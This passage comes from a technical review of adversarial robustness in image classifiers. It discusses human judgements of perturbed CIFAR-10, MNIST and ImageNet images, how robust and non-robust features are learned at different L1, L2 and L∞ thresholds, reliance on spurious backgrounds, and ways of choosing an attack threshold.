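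The human estimate is also rough, because it comes from only three raters, all from the research team, who judged one network's failures. The attack targeted that network, so the 90.46% does not measure how people would do against an attack designed to fool them, as Bartoldson and colleagues point out.

The attack also did not cause all of the human errors. A clean accuracy of 93.68% means that the network mislabelled 632 test images before the attack, and these are among the 2,629. They may well be hard for people too. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which puts their accuracy on the originals between 85% and 89%, depending on whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points. On those figures, between 31% and 42% of their errors would probably have happened without an attack, and the count of 727 is not corrected for this.

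But the count could also be too low, because AutoAttack searches for changes that alter the network's classification. If a permitted change turns a cat into a dog for human viewers and the network still classifies the image as a cat, the attack doesn't count it as a success. The MNIST researchers avoided this problem by searching for edits without using the networks under test. Nobody did the equivalent for the 7,371 images that the network got right, so the study provides almost no evidence about invariance errors on CIFAR-10.

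### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues had a separate reason to expect a limit near 90%. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic CIFAR-10 data and fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For synthetic data of perfect quality, it is

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in the network and $D$ the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches $E$, which they estimate at 0.48. They convert loss to robust accuracy with a straight line fitted to their networks:

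$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

At $L = 0.48$ this gives 89.8%, close to the human estimate of 90.46%. The match is suggestive, but it depends on the choice of formula, since their alternative formula puts $E$ at 0.52, which gives 86.8% on the same line. Both figures extrapolate far beyond any network they trained. By their estimate, human-level performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips, while their best network took a little over $10^{21}$. A limit on performance could also come from this kind of network and training rather than from invalid images.

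Later scores are too low to test the prediction. In late 2020 the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 65.87% at 8/255, and an ordinary network had 0.00%. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, raised the 73.71% to 75.28% without retraining, which is still about 15 points below the supposed ceiling. They added a step before each activation function that replaces values close to a channel's average with the average itself, so that an attacker cannot exploit small deviations there. Having independent raters label the failures of other networks would test the prediction more directly.

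*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) offers a very small version of that test. Fort had co-developed a defence that combines predictions from many layers of a network and several resolutions of the image. Other researchers reported an attack that almost completely broke it, but their code started each of up to 20 rounds from the previous round's altered image, so the total change could reach 160/255 instead of the intended 8/255. They acknowledged the mistake. With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100.

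Fort then looked at attacks that still succeeded within the limit. One changed the network's answer from "house" to "road", and another changed it from "sea" to "mountain". A lecture audience saw both altered images with a short list of possible classes and mostly agreed with the network's new answers. Fort argues that such cases are not really failures of robustness, and says they are "not infrequent" among successful attacks on this defence.

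This is weak evidence about how often it happens, because there were only two images, the audience had few options, and Fort has an interest in the defence looking good. Still, the defence is quite different from the network that Bartoldson and colleagues tested, so the effect is probably not peculiar to one design.

### Small changes that redirect human judgements

CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so people have little detail to judge them by. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and limited the L2 size of the changes, mostly to 30 or less. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 distance. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random noise of up to 30 does not affect what people recognise.

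They computed the changes on four versions of the same network, one trained ordinarily and three trained adversarially at L2 thresholds of 1, 3 and 10. People recruited online saw each altered image for a fifth of a second and then chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

When the changes came from the network trained at 3 and had an L2 size of 30, about 90% of the time people did not choose the original category. Changes of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect. When the robust networks were used to compute changes towards a particular category, people picked that category about 60% of the time, against 11% for random guessing. Gaziv and colleagues also blended in part of a real photograph of the target class, within the same L2 limit, but this had no measurable effect.

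The short viewing time does not seem to explain the result, since varying it between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues found that attacks on ordinary networks could also mislead people, but only when people had very little time to look.

An L2 size of 30 is well above the usual thresholds, though. These images have 150,528 colour values, so a change of that size shifts a typical value by about 0.077, or 20/255. The largest change under an L∞ limit of 8/255 has an L2 size of 12.2. Under 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet, it is 6.1.

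Gaziv and colleagues also estimated the L2 size at which people start to choose the target more than 10% of the time, which was 9 for their most effective network. Every change within the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 has a smaller L2 size than that, which is some evidence that the limit preserves the label. But another attack might need a smaller change, and making people abandon the original category may be easier than steering them to a particular new one. The 8/255 ball includes changes with an L2 size above 9, but it may not contain the successful ones, since an L2 attack can change individual pixels by more than 8/255.

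Changes also typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as they disrupted those of a second robust network of the same kind. So attacks of some sizes should fool such a network on many images that people still recognise.

Later work has extended these findings from judgements to brain activity. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Gaziv and others in which images optimised on robust networks also affected responses in the visual cortex of non-human primates. It also cites a 2026 study by Prince and colleagues in which robust networks gave stronger control over neural responses than ordinary networks did.

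### Why attacks on robust networks affect people more

An attack changes whatever the network relies on. For a linear feature with weights $a$, the most damaging change under an L2 limit is

$$\delta = \pm\,\varepsilon\,\frac{a}{\|a\|_2},$$

with the sign chosen to count against the label. The change is therefore a faint copy of the feature's own weight pattern. Deep networks are not linear, but attacks on them take many small steps and treat the network as roughly linear at each one.

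In the example with strokes, background and texture, an ordinary classifier would rely heavily on the texture. Reversing the texture takes a change of little more than 0.02 per pixel, and a person who never paid attention to it sees no difference. Adversarial training at a larger threshold makes the network rely less on the texture. An attack must then alter a feature with a higher critical epsilon, such as the strokes, which people also use. In real photographs, the equivalents of the strokes might be outlines, large patches of colour or coarse fur.

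This explains why two changes of equal L2 size can have such different effects in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues. The network trained at a threshold of 3 influenced people much more than the one trained at 1 and slightly more than the one trained at 10, so raising the training threshold did not always strengthen the effect.

Because of a selection effect, the share of a network's failures that are invalid, meaning that the change destroyed the original label, should rise as networks become more robust, even if the images and the threshold stay the same. Suppose that 7% of test images have a permitted change that destroys the label. An attack on an ordinary network succeeds on practically every image, usually with a change that people ignore. A network that resisted every label-preserving change would fail only on that 7%, and human judges would find all its failures invalid. The invalid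 share was 28% for the network that Bartoldson and colleagues tested.

Robust networks may still categorize images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures for testing four ImageNet classifiers trained at an L∞ threshold of 4/255. Two of the classifiers assigned each picture to different categories, and sixty people then chose between those two categories. Each classifier agreed with them about half the time, from 48.6% to 51.3%.

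The four scores have to average about 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers predicts whichever category a person picks. The more informative result is that none of the four was much higher than the others. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier whose predictions matched human choices would have scored between 85.5% and 87.9%.

Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people measurably more often.

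These pictures are not small changes to photographs, so the result does not contradict Gaziv and colleagues. Adversarial training directly constrains a network's answers only near its training images. An attack on a robust network can therefore find changes that people respond to, even though the network and people often disagree about other images.

### What a score at 8/255 still measures

People could still recognise the original class in 1,902 (72%) of the 2,629 images that fooled the network, so those are real mistakes by the network. If people would also recognise the images the network got right, about 93% of the attacked test set keeps a usable label. The threshold therefore remains informative for most CIFAR-10 images.

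The lower bound on invariance errors from the MNIST section, $r + q - 1$, supports the same conclusion. It was 75% for the hand-made MNIST edits at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy $r is 75.28%, and the share $q$ of images whose true label can change is 2.8%. These add up to less than 100%, so the bound does not imply any errors. It would start to imply them at a robust accuracy of about 97%, though that figure may be lower because $q$ could be larger than the study found.

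Small differences between networks are harder to interpret. The gain from 73.71% to 75.28% is 157 images, and the human study found 727 with a doubtful label. On some of the 157, the network may now predict a label that people would reject, and we can't tell how many from the score alone.

Label changes at 8/255 also have only a modest effect on whether a feature counts as robust. In a simplified case with two classes, an ideal feature equals $+1$ or $-1$ according to what people see in the altered image. If a share $q$ of images can change class within the limit, the feature's worst-case correlation with the original label is $1 - 2q$. With $q = 2.8\%$ this is 0.94, and it is still 0.85 if all 727 invalid images count as changed, so the ideal feature is robust by a wide margin. With the 88% found for hand-made MNIST edits at 0.4, the correlation is −0.76, and human judgement itself would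 count as a non-robust feature under the same definition.

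## What models learn when trained at different thresholds

Adversarial training uses an epsilon chosen in advance, and a different choice produces a network that relies on different features. For simple enough problems, one can calculate the change exactly.

### Two normal distributions

Ilyas and colleagues did this for two equally common classes whose points follow normal distributions with opposite means:

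$$y \in \{-1,+1\}, \qquad x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu,\ \Sigma).$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how widely the points of a class spread in each direction. Training here means finding the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ that make the data most likely. The model then labels a new point $x$ as $\text{sign}(x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu)$. If the coordinates are independent, $\Sigma$ contains only their variances, and the weight on each coordinate is its class offset divided by its variance. A coordinate with very little spread can therefore get a large weight even if the two classes lie close together along it.

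In the robust version, an adversary first moves each point by an L2 distance of up to $\varepsilon$ to make it as unlikely as possible. Training still learns the true mean, but the learned covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which has variance one in every direction. The number $1/\lambda$ is zero without an adversary and grows with $\varepsilon$.

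Take a wide coordinate with variance 1 and a narrow one with variance 0.01, and let $1/\lambda = 0.1$. The learned variances are

$$0.5 + 0.1 + \sqrt{0.1 + 0.25} = 1.19, \qquad 0.005 + 0.1 + \sqrt{0.001 + 0.000025} = 0.137.$$

The ratio between them falls from 100 to about 8.7 because the adversary pushes points away from their class mean, mostly along the narrow coordinate, where a short step makes a point much less likely. It stretches each point's distance from the mean by a factor of 3.7 along the narrow coordinate and 1.09 along the wide one. The model fits the stretched data, so it treats the narrow coordinate as far less dependable than it is.

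The table shows how this affects a classifier when the class means lie 1 on either side of the midpoint on the wide coordinate and 0.2 on either side on the narrow one. Its values follow from the formula, and the last column is the L2 critical epsilon of the classifier's weighted sum.

| 1/λ | Typical L2 change | Ratio of variances | Narrow weight ÷ wide weight | Clean accuracy | Critical epsilon |
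|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 98.7% | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 39 | 7.8 | 97.8% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 8.7 | 1.7 | 90.8% | 0.67 |

The weight on the narrow coordinate shrinks gradually but never reaches zero, whereas the L∞-trained classifier for the digits 5 and 7 gave no weight to pixels below a cut-off. As $1/\lambda$ grows further, the identity matrix dominates and the weights become proportional to the class offsets. These weights define the linear feature with the highest possible L2 critical epsilon. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe robust training as imposing a prior on the features, with $\varepsilon$ setting its strength.

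The same calculation may help explain why attacks on robust networks look meaningful to people. An L2 attack on a linear classifier moves the input along the classifier's weight vector. This direction can be as much as 79 degrees away from the line joining the two class means when the variances differ by a factor of 100, but at most 53 degrees when they differ by a factor of 8.7. The smaller angle makes the attack look more like a move towards the other class.

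The theorem covers only values of $\varepsilon$ below a limit that the paper does not calculate. It also restricts the average size of the changes rather than the size of each one, though this difference vanishes in high dimensions. A more important limitation is that the theorem's adversary tries to make a point unlikely for its own class and ignores the other class, whereas the adversary in ordinary adversarial training tries to cause a wrong answer. I would trust the result to predict the direction of the effect in a real network, but not its size.

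### Networks trained on images with the wrong labels

Photographs may contain many patterns like the narrow coordinate, and the relabelled CIFAR-10 datasets described at the start tested for them. The labels in those datasets match only the small adversarial changes, which push each image towards either a random class or a wrong class that is fixed for its original class.

The perturbations had an L2 size of at most 0.5, which shifts a typical colour value by about 2/255. In a test with an L2 limit of 3 on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, networks trained on the relabelled images classified 87.9% of normal test images correctly with random targets and 64.4% with fixed targets. Networks trained the ordinary way classified 96.6% correctly.

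The CIFAR-10 result shows that the dataset contains useful features that an L2 change of 0.5 can turn towards the wrong class. These features are also non-robust at every larger L2 threshold, but the experiment does not show whether they are robust at 0.1. It also does not directly show whether they are robust at the usual L∞ threshold of 8/255, because each threshold allows some changes that the other forbids.

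Ilyas and colleagues also built the datasets by attacking a network they had adversarially trained at the same L2 threshold of 0.5. The last column below shows how the network trained on fixed targets scores when the test labels are shifted the same way as the training labels, so that "frog" is the expected answer for a dog.

| Network attacked | Random targets | Fixed targets | Fixed targets, shifted test labels |
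|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.5 | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

Perturbations of size 0.5 rarely change the robust network's output, so they add little that predicts the new label. The only strong pattern left in the fixed-target images is that dogs are labeled "frog", and the new network learns that pattern. When the attack targets the ordinary network, the new network learns mostly from the perturbation rather than from the visible dog.

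Goh objected that some robust signal leaks into the perturbations. Suppose a robust feature has a usefulness of 0.5 and the attack moves it by 0.1 towards the new label. With random targets, the original 0.5 averages out because it is unrelated to the new label, but the 0.1 remains and a network can learn from it. This may account for the 25.2% in the table, which is well above the 10% from guessing. With fixed targets, the feature's correlation with the new label would be −0.4 in a two-class version, so leakage can't explain the 43.7%.

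Not every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some for which a new network trained on them learns nothing that carries over to normal images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that useful non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability to adversarial examples.

They also ran the reverse experiment, trying to keep only the features that a robust network uses. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and altered it until the last internal layer of the network trained at 0.5 responded to it as it did to the training image. They gave the altered image the training image's label. They then trained a new network on the altered images without an adversary.

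| Training | Clean | L2 0.25 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, altered images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial at 0.5, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Filtering the data at a threshold of 0.5 gives the network considerable robustness at 0.25 but much less at 0.5. Some of the loss occurs because the altered images look different from normal ones. The network's accuracy at 0.25 was 62.5% on new images altered in the same way.

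### Whether the features help with other kinds of training

All of these networks learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features help methods that learn from images alone. They used the matching procedure just described to make two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one matched to an adversarially trained network and one to an ordinary network. They trained on each version with labels and with three methods that do not use them: contrastive learning, which learns to recognise that two altered copies come from the same picture; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, which removes noise.

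Afterwards they trained a simple linear classifier on what each method had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy of the same method on unaltered images. This ratio was at least 0.791 for the robust version with all four methods, but fell to 0.307 for the non-robust version with the worst method. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ratio for the non-robust version was 0.645 with labels and 0.141 with diffusion.

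Li and colleagues' experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training and not "real" features. In the non-robust images, the visible content comes from the unrelated starting picture, while the pattern that matches the label is faint. A method that never sees the labels is unlikely to learn the faint pattern when the image also contains something clearly visible, such as a truck. The low scores may therefore reflect how faint the features are as much as how little information they carry about the object. The scores are also not evidence against the original claim, which was only that these features predict labels.

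The study also weakens the case that training on the robust images makes a network robust. With an L∞ limit of 4/255 and a stronger set of attacks, a network trained with labels on one robust version of the data had 3.5% robust accuracy, and the worst of the other methods had 0.23%. Copying the features an adversarially trained network uses into the data reproduces only part of the effect of adversarial training.

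### Biomedical images at 4/255 and 8/255

A recent study varied the threshold used for the sorting. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal scans, all reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They limited the changes to 4/255 in L∞. Networks trained on the mislabelled images reached 59.2% on the tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on the chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. (These are balanced accuracies, which count each class equally.)

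They also trained networks adversarially at 4/255 and tested them on normal images and on images with blur, noise, altered contrast and similar corruptions.

| Images | Ordinary training, normal | Adversarial training, normal | Ordinary training, corrupted | Adversarial training, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

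Adversarial training lowered accuracy on normal images in all five datasets and raised it on corrupted images in all but the chest X-rays. The corruptions are artificial, and none of the networks trained on corrupted images. Such training might have narrowed the gap.

Mouton and colleagues then repeated the tests on normal images at 8/255. The adversarially trained networks became slightly less accurate on every dataset, which makes sense because the larger ball leaves fewer robust features. The networks trained on mislabelled images improved slightly on some datasets and worsened more on others, but remained well above chance. So the conclusion that medical images contain useful non-robust features holds at both thresholds.

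Networks trained on the mislabelled images did not learn more at 8/255 than at 4/255, even though every feature that is non-robust at 4/255 is also non-robust at 8/255, along with others. The larger limit lets the attack make bigger changes to whatever most affects the network under attack, and those patterns need not be the ones that help most on new images. Leakage is also harder to exclude here than on CIFAR-10, because the study used only random targets. The study describes the altered images as looking unchanged to a specialist, but it had no specialists label them.

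### How L1 and L2 training favour spurious features

A robust feature can still be the wrong one to use. A photograph's background may predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with what the object is. Researchers call such features spurious and those that determine the label core. Since L2 favours widespread features, one might expect L2 training to make a network depend more on backgrounds.

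Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied this first in a linear model that predicts a number $Y$ instead of a class:

$$Y = x^\top\theta^{\text{opt}} + W.$$

Here $W$ is random noise, and $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ has non-zero weights only on core features. The spurious features are correlated with the core ones but add no information. For a model with weights $\theta$, they prove that the average squared error under the worst change is

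$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_*\big)^2,$$

where $\sigma_\theta$ is the typical size of the model's error on clean data, $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi}$, and $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$. The norm $\|\theta\|_*$ is the same dual norm that appears in the critical epsilon. As $\varepsilon$ grows, it becomes worth accepting more clean error for a smaller dual norm.

An extreme case shows how the norm matters. Suppose a spurious feature is an exact copy of a core feature. A model that puts a weight of 1 on the core feature makes the same predictions on clean data as a model that puts a weight of 0.5 on each feature.

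| Adversary | Dual norm, core only | Dual norm, half on each |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| L∞ | 1 | 1 |

Splitting the weight equally between the two features halves the damage an L1 adversary can do and cuts the damage from an L2 adversary by 29%. It doesn't help against an L∞ adversary, which can change both features by the full amount at once. But if the spurious feature is three times as large as the core one, putting a weight of one third on the spurious feature alone gives the same predictions and cuts the L∞ damage by two thirds.

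The theorem establishes only the formula, so Moayeri and colleagues minimised it numerically to find out which features a model would use in an example with two core and three spurious features. Under L1 and L2, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose with $\varepsilon$. Under L∞, the model ignored these features until their scale increased.

### Backgrounds in photographs

The image tests used ten ImageNet networks trained with L2 thresholds from 0.25 to 5 and ten trained with L∞ thresholds from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Two of the tests paste objects onto new backgrounds. In ImageNet-9, the new background comes from another image of the same class or from a random class, and the drop in accuracy from the first case to the second measures reliance on backgrounds. Waterbirds places land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The bird and background match in 95% of its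 training images, and the test compares accuracy on matching and mismatched images.

| Test | L2-trained networks with a larger drop than an ordinary one | L∞-trained networks with a larger drop |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The drops in accuracy mostly grew with the training threshold. For one network design, random backgrounds lowered accuracy on ImageNet-9 by 9.7% of its value after ordinary training and by 18.9% after L2 training at a threshold of 5. The L2 result is convincing, but the L∞ result, five or six out of ten, is about what one would see if L∞ training had no consistent effect.

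Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate in general. The same design classified 75.8% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly after normal training and 56.1% after adversarial training at an L2 threshold of 5, so a larger drop could partly reflect a weaker network. To check this, Moayeri and colleagues divided accuracy on two other datasets by accuracy on ImageNet. On images with blur and noise, which affect object and background alike, the ratio stayed roughly constant. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and surroundings, the ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks. This supports their explanation, although ObjectNet changes the viewpoint and rotation as well as the background.

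Another test added noise to either the object or the background and compared the loss of accuracy. L2 training made networks less sensitive to the object relative to the background on both datasets tested. L∞ training did so on the dataset with ten broad classes but not on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that backgrounds differ less between 1,000 fine-grained classes, so a smaller change is enough to make a background match the wrong class. The background's critical epsilon would then be lower.

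They also showed that a spurious feature, one unrelated to what the pictures show, can raise robust accuracy. They tinted CIFAR-10 images by adding 0.25 to one colour channel, usually red for five of the classes and green for the other five, and trained ordinary networks on them. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the higher the accuracy under attack, and the gain was up to four times as large as the gain on clean images. The critical epsilon explains why. If the tint matches 95% of the time, the average red value differs by 0.225 between the two groups, so each group's average is about 0.11 from the midpoint. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the L∞ critical epsilon for telling the groups apart is then about 29/255. This is well above the usual threshold of 8/255, so the tint counts as a robust feature.

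### When L∞ training reduces the reliance

In some tests on a larger network, Moayeri and colleagues found that L∞ training made the network rely less on backgrounds than ordinary training did. Their theory allows L∞ training to leave spurious features unused, but it does not explain a reduction in their use, because ordinary training already gives these features zero weight in their linear model.

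Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, used a classification problem in which ordinary training relies on a spurious feature. The core feature is normally distributed around $+\mu_1$ or $-\mu_1$, depending on the label. The spurious feature is distributed around $\pm\mu_2$, and its sign matches the label with probability $\zeta$. Because the core feature is noisy, a classifier gains accuracy by using both.

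To keep the mathematics manageable, they replaced adversarial training with two stages. They trained a classifier on clean data, shifted every training point against its label using that classifier, and trained a second classifier on the shifted points. They tested both classifiers on data where the spurious feature matches the label only half the time. The L∞ threshold was 0.01, with $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ between 0.5 and 3. Experiments with ordinary adversarial training on synthetic two-dimensional data gave the same pattern:

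- When the spurious feature almost always matches the label and separates the classes better than the core feature does, both L2 and L∞ perturbations can lower accuracy on the balanced test data.
- When the match is only moderate, L∞ perturbations can raise that accuracy, even in many cases where the spurious feature is easier to separate.
- When the match is very strong, L∞ perturbations can still help if the core feature is the easier one to separate.

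A calculation with critical epsilons explains most of this, though neither paper makes it. Under L∞, the critical epsilon is $\mu_1$ for the core feature and $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2$ for the spurious feature, whose mismatches cancel some of its matches. The L∞ adversary subtracts the same $\varepsilon$ from the usefulness of both, so the feature with the smaller critical epsilon loses a larger share of its usefulness, and training shifts weight to the other feature.

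With $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 1.5$, the spurious feature has a critical epsilon of 0.6 if it matches the label 70% of the time and 1.35 if it matches 95% of the time. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the core feature's remaining usefulness is proportional to 0.7 in both cases. The spurious feature's is proportional to 0.3 in the 70% case, so its usefulness relative to the core feature falls from 0.6 to 0.43. In the 95% case it is proportional to 1.05, so its relative usefulness rises from 1.35 to 1.5. L∞ training therefore reduces reliance on the spurious feature in the 70% case and increases it in the 95% case. This fits Moayeri and colleagues' finding that L∞ training favours spurious features only if they have the larger scale.

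An L2 adversary behaves differently because it shifts each feature in proportion to its weight. In this problem, the mismatches give the spurious feature extra variance within each class, so an ordinary classifier gives it less weight for the same class offset. The L2 adversary therefore reduces the spurious feature's usefulness by a smaller fraction than the core feature's, and adversarial training shifts weight towards the spurious feature. In the two-Gaussian theorem, the narrow, dependable coordinate also lost weight to the wide one.

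The evidence for the L∞ exceptions is still limited. A shift of 0.01 is at most 2% of the class offsets that Wang and colleagues used, so the changes in accuracy are bound to be small. Their calculations also gave every feature the same spread, so the feature that best separated the classes also had the largest offset. In real images, a faint texture with almost no variation may separate two classes perfectly but have a tiny critical epsilon, and L∞ training would then suppress it however easy it is to learn. Wang and colleagues say that separability is difficult to measure in real data. For a new set of photographs, testing the trained network on images with swapped backgrounds is probably a better guide than either theory.

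## Choosing a threshold and reporting across many

Researchers settled on the usual thresholds by looking at images and copying earlier work. Some have since tried to derive a threshold from the data, from a model's weaknesses or from an attacker's budget. Others report results over a range of thresholds instead of choosing one.

### Distance between classes

One could set epsilon below half the smallest distance between images with different labels, so that no allowed perturbations could make two such images identical. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L∞ distance from each training image and each test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table shows the smallest of these distances.

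| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Epsilon they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The distances for the first two datasets exclude a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. Every distance is more than twice the epsilon in its row, and on MNIST this would still be true with an epsilon of 0.3.

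Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can achieve perfect robust accuracy on data like these by giving each input the label of the class with the nearest member. If the classes are at least $2r$ apart and an adversary moves an image by less than $r$, the image is still within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so its label stays the same. They conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on these datasets and attribute the shortfall of real networks to the training methods.

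The measurements cover only the images that were collected. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) measured the same distances in samples of 10,000 images and found minimums of 0.88 for MNIST and 0.27 for CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues searched the whole training sets and found smaller minimums of 0.737 and 0.212. Adding images to a sample can lower the minimum but not raise it, and nobody knows how far it would fall. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but expect closer pairs to be rare.

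A larger problem is that the adversary's images are not in the dataset, so the distance between the classes does not show where between them the label changes. Suppose a dataset contains dark photographs with a brightness of 0.1, labelled "night", and bright ones at 0.9, labelled "day". If people call everything above 0.3 "day", a change of just over 0.2 alters the true label of a night photograph, even though the 0.8 gap between the classes suggests that any change below 0.4 is safe.

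MNIST has this problem. In the study by Tramèr and colleagues, edits within 0.3 changed the digit that people saw in at least a fifth of the images, even though thresholds up to about 0.37 seem safe given the smallest distance of 0.737. The nearest-member classifier would misclassify all of those edited digits and still score 100% robust accuracy on the original labels.

L∞ distances between digits are also large because a single pixel that is inked in one image and blank in the other is enough to make them so. Almost any 4 and 9 differ in this way, but so do two 4s in different handwriting, which means the large distance has little to do with class.

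### Errors that no classifier can avoid

The smallest distance depends on one pair of images, and a single close pair hardly matters in a dataset of thousands. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, count the errors that close pairs force. If an image from one class is within $2\varepsilon$ of an image from another, the adversary can change both into the image halfway between them. A classifier must give that image one label, so it fails on at least one of the two.

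They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes and linked every pair within $2\varepsilon$. They then looked for the largest number of linked pairs, $m$, that uses no image twice. With $k$ images per class,

$$\text{robust error} \ \ge\ \frac{m}{2k}.$$

With 600 such pairs, for example, at least 600 of the 4,000 images (15%) must fail. Each image may appear in only one pair because a 3 close to ten 7s forces only one error. The classifier can misclassify the 3 and get all ten 7s right. Bhagoji and colleagues prove the result with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. They also show that the bound is exact, meaning some classifier achieves it.

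Under L∞, the bound was zero at almost every threshold below 0.5, the size at which every image can be turned into the same grey square. By this test, an L∞ threshold of 0.4 would be acceptable on MNIST, although hand-made edits of that size changed most digits in the human study.

Under L2, the bound rises to 50%, the error of random guessing, at a much larger threshold on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, so the CIFAR-10 classes are further apart. But adversarial training stopped working at a much smaller threshold on CIFAR-10 (1.5) than on MNIST (3.8). Evidently, knowing that a robust classifier exists is little help in predicting whether training will find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives a theoretical example. One coordinate always reveals the label but is easy to attack. The other coordinates determine the label robustly, but the rule is hard to learn because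 there are so many candidate rules. A classifier with 100% robust accuracy therefore exists, but a learner can easily find one that is perfect on clean data and fragile under attack.

The bound also applies only to the sampled images. Bhagoji and colleagues can calculate the lowest possible error for the distribution itself when the classes are normally distributed. In an example with two independent coordinates of variance 1, the class means lie 1.5 either side of the midpoint in one coordinate and 0.5 either side in the other. An L∞ adversary can cancel up to $\varepsilon$ of each offset. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it cancels the smaller offset entirely, and the best classifier's error rises from 5.7% to 15.9%. Although these classes overlap, points from opposite classes in any finite sample are some distance apart, so counting pairs in the sample would give a bound of zero for a small enough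 $\varepsilon$.

Distances between classes can therefore rule out a threshold, but they cannot show that one is safe. Risse and colleagues found that the closest MNIST images of different classes are an L2 distance of 3.03 apart. Tramèr and Boneh used an L2 limit of 2, which is more than half of this, so a classifier must make an error on at least one pair of digits. For CIFAR-10, Risse and colleagues say errors become unavoidable at an L∞ threshold of about 0.25, which is close to the full distance between the nearest images of different classes. The threshold should be half that distance, because the adversary can move both images.

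### A target success rate

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, choose the threshold by how much damage it does. They work with tables of data instead of images, and with random forests, in which many decision trees vote on the answer. Their success rate is the share of accuracy that an attack destroys:

$$\eta(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\text{robust accuracy at } \varepsilon}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

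They train an ordinary forest, then search for the L∞ threshold at which $\eta$ is 10%. They keep the target low because detectors are likely to flag larger changes. The resulting thresholds range from 0.06 for German credit records to 0.000152 for a set of online payments, a factor of almost 400.

This is a sensible way to make a benchmark neither too easy nor too hard, which they needed to compare training methods. But it doesn't account for whether the right answer stays the same within the threshold, or whether an attacker could make the changes.

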